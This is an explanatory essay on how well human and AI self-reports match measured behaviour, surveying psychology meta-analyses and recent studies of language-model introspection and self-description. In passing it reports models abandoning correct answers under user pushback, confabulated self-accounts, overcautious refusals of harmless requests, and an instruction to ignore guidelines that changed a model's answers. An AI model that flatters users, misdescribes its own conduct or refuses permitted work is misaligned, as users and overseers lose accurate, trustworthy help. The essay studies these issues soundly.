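# Human Self-Assessment Research and the Reading of AI Self-Reports

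## What a self-report claims and how its accuracy is scored

A self-report is a statement that a person or an AI system makes about its own abilities, traits, behaviour, reasons or inner states. Psychologists have collected self-reports from people for decades and compared them with test scores, records of what each person did, and the opinions of others who know the person. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce self-reports too. These reports are fluent and cost almost nothing to produce, so it is tempting to use them as evidence about systems that are expensive to test in other ways.

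The following two self-reports are invented. A student finishes a ten-question geography quiz and tells a friend: "I'm good at geography, and I always check my work. I'm 90% sure about the Nile question. I left the last one blank because time ran out. I was nervous the whole way through." A user asks a chatbot about a program it has just repaired, and the chatbot answers: "I'm strong at Python, and I don't drop a correct answer because someone objects. I'm 90% sure this fix works. I used a dictionary because lookups are faster. I found the problem interesting."

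Each speech makes five kinds of claim, and they need different evidence. A self-report's criterion is the independent measure someone scores it against.

| Kind of claim | Student | Chatbot | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Good at geography | Strong at Python | A test score |
| Typical behaviour | Always checks work | Keeps a correct answer under pressure | Recorded behaviour; for people, also observers' ratings |
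| Confidence in one answer | 90% on the Nile | 90% on the fix | Whether the answer is right, over many such answers |
| Reason for acting | Time ran out | Faster lookups | An experiment that changes the supposed cause |
| Inner state | Nervous | Interested | Usually none that settles the matter |

Behaviour is in one respect easier to check in a model than in a person, because a researcher can put the model in the same situation hundreds of times. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, for each subject in a large multiple-choice exam, and compared that rate with the model's own prediction. The measured rate is noisy because the number of trials is limited, and a poor score against a noisy measure is weak evidence against a self-report. They therefore also estimated the correlation that a perfect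 predictor could reach given the noise, and excluded cases where the behaviour was too erratic or too constant to rank.

A single answer can't show whether a stated confidence was accurate. The Nile answer is right or wrong, and either result is compatible with "90% sure". But a researcher can check many answers the speaker gave with 90% confidence, and about nine in ten should be right. The match between stated confidence and the share of right answers is called calibration.

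Stated reasons are harder still to score, because a reason may be plausible and yet have had no influence. One remedy is to build a case in which the experimenter knows the real reason. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to choose products for fictional characters, each of whom had hidden numerical preferences over five attributes such as price and noise. The training examples included choices but never the preferences. The researchers then used the model's choices to work out how much weight it gave each attribute, and asked it to state those weights in a separate conversation. At one point in training, the model could do the task but not describe how it did it. Its choices followed the intended preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights barely matched the weights behind its choices (0.25).

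Nervousness has correlates, such as a racing heart, but nobody treats the pulse as conclusive evidence of how the student felt. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) points out that consciousness researchers often take the person's own report as the best marker available. That leaves nothing independent to score the report against. The chatbot's report of "interesting" isn't accepted even as the best available marker.

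### Rank accuracy and mean bias

Even when a self-report can be checked against a criterion, it can be accurate in one way and inaccurate in another. Suppose five people take a ten-question quiz and then guess their own scores.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Elif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Own guess | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Rank accuracy is how well self-reports put cases in order. Researchers usually express it as a correlation with the criterion, which runs from +1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed). Here it is +1 because whoever guessed higher also scored higher. Mean bias is the average of guess minus score, which is +2 here because all five guessed two points too high. A teacher who wants the strongest of the five for a team can go by the guesses and pick Elif. But if the teacher wants only people who scored 7 or more, going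 by the guesses would admit three people when only one qualifies.

The opposite failure is also possible. If all five had guessed 5, the errors would cancel and the mean bias would be zero, but the guesses couldn't be used to tell anyone apart. Their average error, ignoring the sign, would be 1.2 points, compared with 2 points for the guesses in the table, so by that measure the group with no self-knowledge does better. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study, similarly gave a constant answer, predicting for every exam subject that it would cave 0% of the time. Correlation is undefined for a constant, and Blandfort and Pawar scored such answers as zero.

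The cases can be people, different models, or different situations for one model. A speaker may do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. When the behaviour is harmful, a self-flattering report is below the true rate, so its mean bias is negative.

A single statement isn't enough to calculate either number. Someone with only one self-description has to estimate both from the record of similar reports by similar speakers, and the estimates are less reliable the less similar those reports and speakers are.

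### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists had all called "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking one's score is higher than it is, as when a student believes she got five questions right but got three. Overplacement is thinking one's rank is higher than it is, as when she believes she was best in the class but half the class beat her. The better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above their average peer, is a form of overplacement. Overprecision is being too certain of a belief, whether the belief is too high or too low. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below 5, and twenty of them scored above it, the group is overprecise, even though those twenty underestimated their scores.

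To measure overplacement fairly, one has to subtract any real superiority. Moore and Healy therefore computed:

overplacement = (estimate of own score − estimate of another's score) − (own score − the other's score)

Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 short quizzes, some easy and some very hard. On the hard quizzes the students overestimated their scores, guessing 1.50 out of 10 on average when they actually scored 0.71. On the easy ones they slightly underestimated, guessing 8.64 when they scored 8.86. Placement showed the opposite pattern, with people tending to think they were worse than others on hard tasks and better than others on easy ones. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their estimates move towards what they expected beforehand, and move further when they guess about others. Suppose a student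 expects scores of around 5, and she and everybody else get 1. She might guess 2 for herself and 3 for the rest. She has overestimated her score by one point, but by the formula her overplacement is (2 − 3) − (1 − 1) = −1.

Evidence of one error is therefore not evidence of another. Checking "I solve most problems of this kind" requires only the speaker's own results, while checking "I am better at this than other assistants" also requires the other assistants' results. Overestimation and overprecision cannot be distinguished from confidence in a single answer, because being too sure that an answer is right is both. Moore and Healy avoided this problem by asking participants for the probability of every possible score on the whole quiz.

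### Where a model's description of itself comes from

The student learned to describe her life as she lived it. A language model learns to talk about itself in a different way, and how it learns matters for judging how reliable its self-reports are.

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Much of that text consists of people describing themselves, and some consists of fictional robots describing themselves. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the network learns from this text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. The Assistant's self-reports can still draw on human self-descriptions. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it, the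 model said it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. It probably learned this claim from the many human writers who have described their work in those words.

In post-training, the next stage, developers train the network on selected example dialogues and then towards the answers that they or their raters prefer. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces how this affects self-description in small models whose developers published the training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" does not occur in the Pile, a pretraining collection of 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text). In Dolma, a later collection that does contain chatbot transcripts, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the example dialogues for the model OLMo 2, it occurs about 2,664 times per billion. Training on preferred answers then reduced the rate at which OLMo 2 claimed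 an inner life in reply to a plain question from 25.2% to 12.4%. Nobody compared the sentences with what was happening inside the network at any stage, because raters see only text. Šekrst concludes that the trained denials are no better evidence than trained affirmations would be, which seems right as far as the training goes.

Those models have about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. The leading companies do not publish their training text, but they do acknowledge its influence. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "inevitably shapes Claude's personality, identity, and self-perception", and that it trains Claude on documents like that one. The forum post *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* reports that when models were asked whether they thought they were conscious, Claude Opus 4.5 professed uncertainty, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1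 Pro answered no. Different company policies could produce that pattern even if nothing relevant differed inside the models.

The prompt can also shape a self-report. Chatbots usually receive hidden instructions before the user's first message, and *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes how these typically begin with the model's name and who trained it. A chatbot that gives its name correctly may simply be repeating them. The user's wording matters too. When Šekrst asked OLMo 2 "Are you conscious?", it said no in 23 of 25 trials. When it was instructed to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25.

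Finally, the model's internal states may contribute to its self-reports. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activity pattern that text in capital letters produces inside Claude Opus 4.1, added that pattern during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The prompt didn't reveal the answer, but the model sometimes reported something like shouting. With the best settings, it detected and named injected concepts in about 20% of trials. Internal states can therefore sometimes affect a self-report, but the wording of an ordinary reply doesn't show whether they did.

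### Introspection and privileged access

Introspection is reporting one's own internal state by a process that depends on that state, and not only on what an observer could see. Privileged access means knowing one's own states or tendencies better than an observer who has the same outside evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a hungry person, who usually just knows they are hungry, while a friend has to infer it from the time of day and the person's glances at the menu.

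Researchers disagree about what counts as introspection in a model. Comșa and Shanahan require only that a report be accurate and that the state it describes help to cause it. By that standard, a model introspects if it reads its own erratic prose and correctly infers that its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, must be high. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes. He correctly says that he has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but he has not introspected. The paper counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same or less computation.

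Lindsey and, more strictly, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also require the system to represent its state as its own. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. The rule could be highly reliable without monitoring anything in the sense they care about. This requirement matters a good deal for theories of mind, but less for someone deciding whether to believe a report, since a reliable report is useful even if the system doesn't meet the requirement. That person needs to know whether the report depends on the state and whether it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for models on the second question as mixed.

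People are an imperfect standard of comparison here. Some philosophers and psychologists, whose work Comșa and Shanahan review, doubt that humans ever observe their own minds directly. They think people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, often after the fact.

A self-report can also be true without introspection or privileged access. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design for such networks). The model can say this because its training included the sentence, much as a person can state her blood type from a donor card. If the developers changed the design but kept the same training dialogues, the model would still give the same answer, which would then be false.

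## How well people's self-ratings match tests and the ratings of others

About a century ago, psychologists began to hope that they could replace expensive tests by asking people to estimate their own abilities, for instance by saying how far they agreed with "I have good mental arithmetic skills". Neubauer and Hofer (2022), in *Believing in one's abilities*, describe dozens of studies that compared such estimates with test scores, school grades and sports trainers' judgments. The estimates matched these measures only weakly.

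A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one average. Mabe and West (1982) pooled 267 correlations between self-rated and measured ability from 55 studies and found an average of .29. Freund and Kasten (2011), in *How Smart Do You Think You Are?*, looked only at intelligence and its parts, such as verbal and numerical ability, and found an average of .33 across 154 correlations. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, averaged 22 meta-analyses, including these two, and again found .29. Their data came from more than 330,000 people, according to Iowa State University (2014). All 22 results were positive, and only one was above .39.

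### What .29 means for one person's rating

For an ability scored like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, the best guess at a stranger's score is 100, with a 95% chance that her score lies between about 71 and 129. Suppose she then rates herself one standard deviation above the average self-rating, which is higher than about five people in six rate themselves. If self-ratings correlate .29 with scores, the best guess rises by .29 × 15, to about 104, and the 95% range becomes 76 to 132, so her rating leaves almost as much uncertainty as before.

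Picking the more able of two strangers from their self-ratings alone is also only a little better than tossing a coin. If ratings and scores both follow bell curves, the person with the higher self-rating is more able about 59% of the time. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a textbook chapter from W. W. Norton, illustrates a correlation of .30 with a table of 65 right and 35 wrong out of 100. Those figures are correct when each measure has only two values, high and low, but they overstate accuracy for scores that run along a scale.

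The correlation also varies widely between abilities. The table below gives Zell and Krizan's correlations, and its last column converts each into the chance of picking the more able of two people from their self-ratings, again assuming bell curves.

| Ability | Correlation with the criterion | Chance of picking the abler of two |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | .63 | 72% |
| Academic ability | .33 | 61% |
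| Intelligence | .33 | 61% |
| Sports | .31 | 60% |
| Job skills | .26 | 58% |
| Medical skills | .22 | 57% |
| Memory | .15 | 55% |
| Nonverbal skills, such as telling when someone is lying | .09 | 53% |

The correlations are weak partly because the tests are noisy, which lowers a correlation however well people know themselves. Ten of the 22 meta-analyses gave results both with and without a correction for this noise, and the correction raised the average from .27 to .35, which is still modest. Zell and Krizan also stress that these correlations measure how well self-ratings match people's rank relative to others, not whether people overrate or underrate themselves on average. People do overrate themselves on average, as a later section describes.

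### What makes self-ratings more accurate

People rate themselves more accurately when the question is specific. Across seven meta-analyses that allowed the comparison, self-ratings of a particular skill correlated .28 with performance, and self-ratings of a broad ability .18. In Zell and Krizan's example, how well someone thinks they shoot free throws should predict their free throws better than how athletic they think they are. A broad word also leaves room for a flattering definition, so a good swimmer who can't catch a ball may call himself athletic with swimming in mind. Freund and Kasten likewise found that self-ratings were more accurate for numerical ability than for general intelligence, and more accurate when the question named a clear comparison group.

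Self-ratings matched performance slightly better on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones (.32 against .26), and better on simple tasks than on complex ones (.32 against .20). However, each comparison rests on only two meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. They also found that self-ratings matched objective scores better than they matched the judgments of supervisors or teachers (.30 against .22). This difference may have little to do with self-knowledge, because supervisors' judgments also contain errors.

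Zell and Krizan suspect that feedback explains the two extremes in the table. Someone speaking a foreign language finds out within seconds whether the listener has understood. Someone who decides that a colleague is lying rarely finds out whether it was true, so they may never learn how good they are at spotting lies. The explanation is plausible, but Zell and Krizan did not measure how much feedback people had received. One of their results also seems to count against it, since people who rated themselves after taking the test were hardly more accurate than people who did so before (.29 versus .27). But people can take a test without learning their score. Earlier experiments suggest that people with a low opinion of their ability find the same test harder, even when they do equally well, so taking it can confirm what they already believed.

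### Agreement with people who know the person

Personality can't be scored against correct answers, so psychologists often compare people's self-ratings with ratings by friends, relatives or colleagues. The correlation between the two, called self-other agreement, is between .30 and .55 for most traits, according to *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality* (de Vries, Broks and colleagues, 2022). It depends heavily on the trait. In *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* (Blatný, Koutná and colleagues, 2026), 296 Czech pupils, aged about 12 at the start, and their class teachers rated the pupils' personalities four times at six-month intervals. Agreement averaged .42 on extraversion, but on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low, it averaged .01 for boys and .08 for girls.

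Neither figure shows whose ratings were accurate. The teachers may have known nothing about their pupils' worries, so the pupils' own ratings could be accurate despite the near-zero agreement. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because two raters can share an error. If a man has told his friends for years that he is bad with money, they will probably agree, even if none of them has seen his accounts.

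To separate accuracy from agreement, a researcher needs a criterion that neither rater has produced, and such criteria are hard to find. In some earlier studies, people predicted events in their own lives and then reported what had happened. They usually predicted better than their friends did, but they had also supplied the criterion. Other studies used behaviour in a laboratory. In one from 1996, acquaintances' ratings correlated .44 with what observers saw, and self-ratings only .28. But an hour in a laboratory may not resemble ordinary life.

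### Four days of recorded behaviour

Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), got around both problems by recording ordinary life. Eighty students at an American university wore a small audio recorder from Friday to Tuesday. It switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the students could not tell when. Ten assistants coded about 300 usable recordings per student for what they could hear, such as talking, laughing, a television or a lecture. Before wearing the recorder, each student rated how much they did each of 20 things compared with the average person. Up to three people who knew the student well, usually a friend, a parent or a romantic partner, later rated the student on the same 20 things.

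Vazire and Mehl also asked 61 other people how accurate they thought such ratings would be. They expected self-ratings to be more accurate on everything except laughing, where they expected a tie. But the students' self-ratings and the ratings by people who knew them each had an average correlation of .26 with the recordings. Averaging several informants' ratings makes them steadier, so Vazire and Mehl also tested a single friend's ratings, which still correlated at .23.

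| Behaviour | Self-rating and recordings | Others' rating and recordings | Self-rating and others' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | .55 | .39 | .57 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 | .36 |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 | .56 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 | .10 |
| Being outdoors | .11 | .05 | .39 |
| Average of all 20 | .26 | .26 | .38 |

The row for being outdoors shows why agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. Students and informants agreed fairly well about who spent a lot of time outside, but neither group's ratings correlated much with the recordings. The averages show a similar pattern. Each group's ratings correlated with the recordings at .26, so if recorded behaviour had been all the two sets of ratings had in common, they would have correlated with each other at about .26 × .26, or .07. They correlated at .38, so they must have had a good deal in common that was not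 in the recordings.

Part of that was probably real knowledge, since four days is a short sample and a mother also knows how her child behaves in other weeks. But part of it was error. On a scale where 4 meant the same as the average person, students rated their own laughing at 5.4, and people who knew them rated it at 5.2. Both ratings are too high, because the typical student can't laugh more than average. The informants' ratings were about as flattering as the students' own, so asking a friend doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

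Self-ratings and informants' ratings complemented each other, and together they correlated .33 with the recordings. Self-ratings were clearly more accurate for arguing, while informants' ratings were clearly more accurate for attending class and talking one-on-one. With 20 behaviours and fewer than 80 students, chance could have produced one of these differences. Vazire and Mehl also acknowledge that a recorder picks up laughing but not kindness, and that some informants lived in other towns and had not seen the student at university.

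The correlations above show whether ratings put the students in the right order for one behaviour at a time. *This Examined Life* (Tenney, Vazire and Mehl, 2013) used data from the same project to test whether each student knew which of 17 behaviours they did unusually often and which unusually rarely. The average correlation was .17 for the students and .18 for the people who knew them. Individual scores ran from −.52 to .72, but a correlation over only 17 items is so unstable that chance alone could produce about that much spread. A single low score is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks self-knowledge. The scores still carried some information, because students who knew their own behaviour better had friends and relatives who reported better relationships with them (.33). Since the study used the same recordings, it doesn't independently confirm that self-ratings and ratings by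 others are equally accurate.

### Who knows what: the self-other knowledge asymmetry model

Self-ratings and ratings by others may be equally accurate on average but accurate about different traits. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model, which uses two properties of a trait to predict which rating will be more accurate.

One factor in whether people judge a trait more accurately in themselves than others do is how observable the trait is. A person has access to her own thoughts and feelings, which others can only infer, but others can observe her face, voice and manner better than she can. She should therefore be the better judge of how anxious she is, though others might well be better at judging how much she dominates a meeting.

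The other is evaluativeness, or how good or bad it is to have the trait. People have much more at stake in whether they are intelligent or attractive than in whether they are talkative. The more a person has at stake, the more her wishes and fears distort her judgment of herself. Her friends have less at stake, so they should judge her more accurately on such traits.

Together, a trait's visibility and how value-laden it is predict who should judge it better. People should be the better judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to see and fairly neutral, such as anxiety, while others should be better at judging traits that are visible and value-laden, such as intelligence. Both should judge talkativeness well, because it is easy to see and fairly neutral.

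Vazire tested the model on 165 people, who rated themselves and were rated by four friends and up to four strangers. The participants took an IQ test and joined a group discussion with no appointed leader, which showed who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and assistants later watched the videos for nervous movements of the hands and mouth. Vazire reports in the essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) that self-ratings were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem, but less accurate for intelligence and creativity. The two did not differ in accuracy for assertiveness and talkativeness. Strangers rated extraversion as accurately as friends and the participants themselves did, according to *Others may know us better than we know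 ourselves, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2010).

People rated their own anxiety more accurately than others rated it, even though the criterion was nervousness visible on video, which should have favoured the others. This makes the anxiety result stronger than it first looks. For visible traits, the result is weaker than the model might lead one to expect, because visibility alone gave others no advantage. Others were more accurate only on visible traits that people also badly want to have.

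Vazire found that friends and relatives rated participants' intelligence more favorably than the participants rated their own, but the people they rated highest tended to score highest. Self-ratings were less inflated but nearly useless for ranking people. As Vazire put it in an article for the Association for Psychological Science, some people overestimated their intelligence, others underestimated it, and their views had almost no relationship to reality. In the terms of the previous section, friends and relatives had the larger mean bias and the better rank accuracy.

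### Where the model fits and where it doesn't

One of the recorded behaviours, arguing, had already gone against the model. Arguing is easy to hear and undesirable, so the model predicts that other people will rate it more accurately, but people's own ratings were far more accurate. When Vazire and Mehl tested whether observability or desirability explained the differences between their 20 behaviours, they found only that others were more accurate about desirable ones. They called the analysis inconclusive because the behaviours were so few and so similar.

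Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested the model on specific abilities. The participants were 233 Austrian pupils aged about 14 and 215 aged about 18. In the creativity test, for example, pupils listed as many original uses as they could for an umbrella, a plastic bottle and a shoe. Pupils rated themselves on each ability straight after its test, and two randomly chosen classmates also rated them.

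Verbal intelligence fitted the model's prediction for a trait that people prize. Among the 14-year-olds, only classmates judged it accurately, though the 18-year-olds had some insight into their own. Pupils were better than their classmates at judging how well they handled their own emotions, which is hard for a classmate to see. But both pupils and classmates could judge creativity, which Vazire had found to be a blind spot, and numerical ability. Spatial ability fitted no simple pattern, since the older pupils had some idea of their own, but at 14 neither pupils nor classmates could judge it. After several more studies of this kind, Neubauer and Hofer report similar results, and add that romantic partners and close friends were often more accurate than classmates, colleagues or strangers.

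Numerical ability is as value-laden as verbal ability, so the stakes alone can't explain why pupils judged their numerical ability more accurately. The reason may be that pupils get their sums marked right or wrong at school every week, while nobody marks the vocabulary they use in conversation. If so, clear feedback can offset some of the distortion caused by wishes and fears, which would also fit the high accuracy of language learners. None of these studies tested this explanation by varying the feedback.

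### Two questions to ask of a self-report

Despite these exceptions, the model is quite useful for interpreting a single self-report. A reader can ask how observable the trait is and how much the speaker gains from a favorable answer.

The student in the previous section said she had been nervous throughout her geography quiz. Her account is probably the best available, because her friend could hardly have seen the nervousness and reporting it doesn't make her look especially good. The claim "I always check my work" is different, because anyone sitting beside her could watch. People have no general advantage in judging their own visible behaviour, and a record of what she did is better evidence than her opinion or her friend's. The same is true of the chatbot's claim that it doesn't drop a correct answer because someone objects. Its report that it found a problem interesting seems more like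 the student's report of nervousness. But people are good judges of their hidden states because they have feelings to consult, and whether a chatbot has anything comparable is part of the dispute.

A student who says "I'm good at geography" would like that to be true, and a teacher might reward her for saying it. Vazire's results suggest that discounting such claims by a fixed amount would not help much, because people's errors ran in both directions where they had most at stake. Asking her ten geography questions would be a better way to judge her ability than adjusting her self-rating by any amount.

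## Checking a model's self-description against its behaviour

The simplest way to check a chatbot's claim that it keeps a correct answer under pressure is to pressure it and see whether it does. To test many models at once, researchers give each one a questionnaire about a trait and tasks in which the trait should show, then correlate the two sets of scores across the models. The correlation measures rank accuracy but rarely reveals mean bias, because questionnaires and tasks usually have different units.

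### Choices that can spoil the comparison

A low correlation can result from the choice of questionnaire as well as from poor self-description. Most studies have used questionnaires written for people, usually about the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. If a model's extraversion score doesn't predict anything it does, the self-report may be wrong, or chatbots may not differ in extraversion.

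To rule out the second explanation, Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots actually do, such as refusing harmless requests (*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 2026). 240 of them were statements to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 each described a situation and offered four possible replies.

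Small differences in wording can make an item useless. Contreras avoided "always" and "never", which tend to get the same answer from every model, and words like "unnecessarily", because models uniformly deny doing anything unnecessarily. If all models answer alike, their answers can't be correlated with their behaviour. The statements about deference still had this problem to some extent, with all 25 models scoring below 2 out of 5.

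Models also tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. About half of the statements therefore describe the opposite of the trait, and the researcher has to flip those scores before averaging. An early version of the study left some of these scores unflipped. The faulty scores for guardedness, or caution, correlated negatively with the correct ones (−.42). They also correlated positively with behaviour, but that correlation disappeared when Contreras fixed the error.

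A model's answers vary from run to run, so each item needs to be asked more than once. Contreras put every item to every model 30 times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. For the seven models whose exact answer probabilities are available, the 30-run averages matched those probabilities almost perfectly (.999). But repetition removes only random variation. Rankings of the models based on the statements were unrelated to rankings based on the four-option situations (−.07 on average), even though both covered the same tendencies. A model's claim about itself can therefore be repeatable and still depend on the form of the question.

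The tasks have to let a model show the trait being tested. Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each of the five traits in the final questionnaire. For instance, a request for restaurant recommendations let a model be opinionated without requiring it. Each model answered each request five times, for a total of 2,500 replies.

The last step is to score the replies. Counting words or phrases is objective but can miss the trait. Contreras's count of refusal phrases correlated negatively with people's ratings of caution, apparently because it picked up polite deflections, and Contreras discarded it. People can recognise caution, but they are slow and often disagree. Other language models can rate everything cheaply, but they may share the biases of the models they rate. Contreras used all three methods. The 151 human raters gave 906 ratings, covering 300 of the replies. Three model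 judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored all the replies except those from their own developer's models.

### What 25 models claimed and what they did

Contreras used factor analysis, which groups statements that the models answered in similar ways, to find the traits in the questionnaire. The analysis produced five traits, and 100 of the 240 statements fitted clearly into one of them. The traits are responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with them), deference (keeping to the request and withholding judgment), guardedness (refusing doubtful requests and being cautious), boldness (being original and opinionated), and verbosity (adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help).

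| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Human and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved (.51), so the replies differed in real ways that an outsider could see. The models' self-reports hardly reflected those differences (.09). With only 25 models, the correlation for any single trait is uncertain by around .4 in either direction, but the average is less uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18.

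Noise in the human ratings explains some of the shortfall, because even perfect self-reports could have correlated with such noisy ratings at only .55 to .78, depending on the trait. After correcting for this noise, the correlation is .71 for verbosity and between −.18 and .26 for the other four traits. The five corrected correlations average .15, which is still very low.

The mismatch between self-description and behaviour is most informative for guardedness, the trait on which human raters were most consistent and agreed best with the model judges. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than average, and people rated it slightly more guarded. However, most of the 20 requests gave a model little reason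 to be cautious. On the four that did, self-descriptions and human ratings correlated at .35, so self-reported caution may predict behaviour better in situations that call for caution. That figure rests on six to nine ratings per model and could be due to chance, and Contreras treats it only as a lead for further research.

The verbosity result is promising but uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to confirm a true correlation of .40. Self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote, but .35 with offers of further help. The self-reports seem to reflect a habit of adding things nobody asked for, which is what most of the verbosity statements describe.

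### Why consistent answers were not accurate

The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. Psychologists use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, to check whether the items in a scale rise and fall together. A common threshold is .70, and Contreras's five scales scored between .93 and .97. Scores from the first 15 runs also correlated at .965 or higher with scores from the last 15.

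Cronbach's alpha and test-retest reliability are both calculated from answers alone, without any measure of behaviour. A man who believes he is a careful driver will probably agree that he checks his mirrors, keeps his distance and slows down in the rain. His answers fit together because they all come from the same belief, and he will give them again next week whether or not the belief is true. A high alpha shows that a set of answers has a common source. In a language model, that source could be the model's actual behaviour or a description of a good assistant that the model learned in post-training.

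An experiment with human questionnaires suggests that models' self-descriptions are learned. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that the wording of the items often reveals which trait they measure, so a model can recognise the trait and give the approved answer each time. When they reworded the items to make the trait less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. If the consistency had come from a stable tendency in behaviour, the rewording should have affected it much less.

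Post-training also makes self-reports more consistent. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six models before and after post-training and found that their answers about the Big Five personality traits varied 40% less after it. The post-trained models' answers still predicted their behaviour poorly, as described below. Getting the same answer five times when asking a chatbot about itself is therefore very weak evidence that the answer is true.

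### Why agreement with model judges can mislead

Contreras found that self-reports of responsiveness had a correlation of .53 with model judges' ratings and .18 with human ratings of the same trait. Using only model judges would have made the self-reports look fairly accurate. Noise in the human ratings accounts for only part of the difference, since correcting for it raises the correlation with those ratings from .18 to .26.

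Contreras suggests that the models and their judges learned a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model trained on that idea describes itself as responsive, and a judge trained on it gives high marks to replies in that style, even where a human reader sees nothing especially responsive. The length and formatting of the replies did not explain the link between self-descriptions and judges' scores. Using more judges wouldn't remove the link, because judges that share a bias agree with each other.

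The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. If the self-reports, the judges and the human raters all measured the same thing, the self-reports should have correlated at least .53 × .59, or about .31, with the human ratings. The actual correlation is lower, but with only 25 models the difference could be chance. The difference between .53 and .18 is just statistically significant (p = .04), but it wouldn't be after correcting for the five traits tested. Still, anyone who validates a self-report with model judges can take the easy precaution of having people rate a sample of the same replies.

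Judges can misjudge simple traits too. Their ratings of verbosity correlated .87 with word count, while people's ratings correlated .44. The judges were largely measuring length, which is only part of what people meant by verbosity.

### Human questionnaires and scenario tests

Studies with questionnaires written for people have reached similar results by different methods. Han and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-control, followed by tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model was told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and decided how many to turn over. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma with a user's conflicting opinion, to test for sycophancy, the tendency to give way to the user. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were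 in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This test partly measures whether models resemble people. Agreeable people may be more inclined to give way, but a model could report its agreeableness accurately and still fail the test if agreeableness and giving way aren't correlated in models. This objection applies less to a second experiment, in which Han and colleagues instructed the models to play an agreeable character. The models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but their sycophancy hardly changed.

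Song and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by measuring the same values and traits through both questionnaires and replies to users. They took 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five ready-made replies, and calculated how likely each of eight models was to produce each reply. Earlier research had established which replies appealed to people with which values. They then ranked ten values, such as power and pleasure, for each model, both from its questionnaire answers and from the replies it favoured. The rankings from two values questionnaires correlated at .74 with each other, but at only .31 and .28 with the rankings from the replies. For the Big Five personality traits, the corresponding correlations were .77, .26 and .11.

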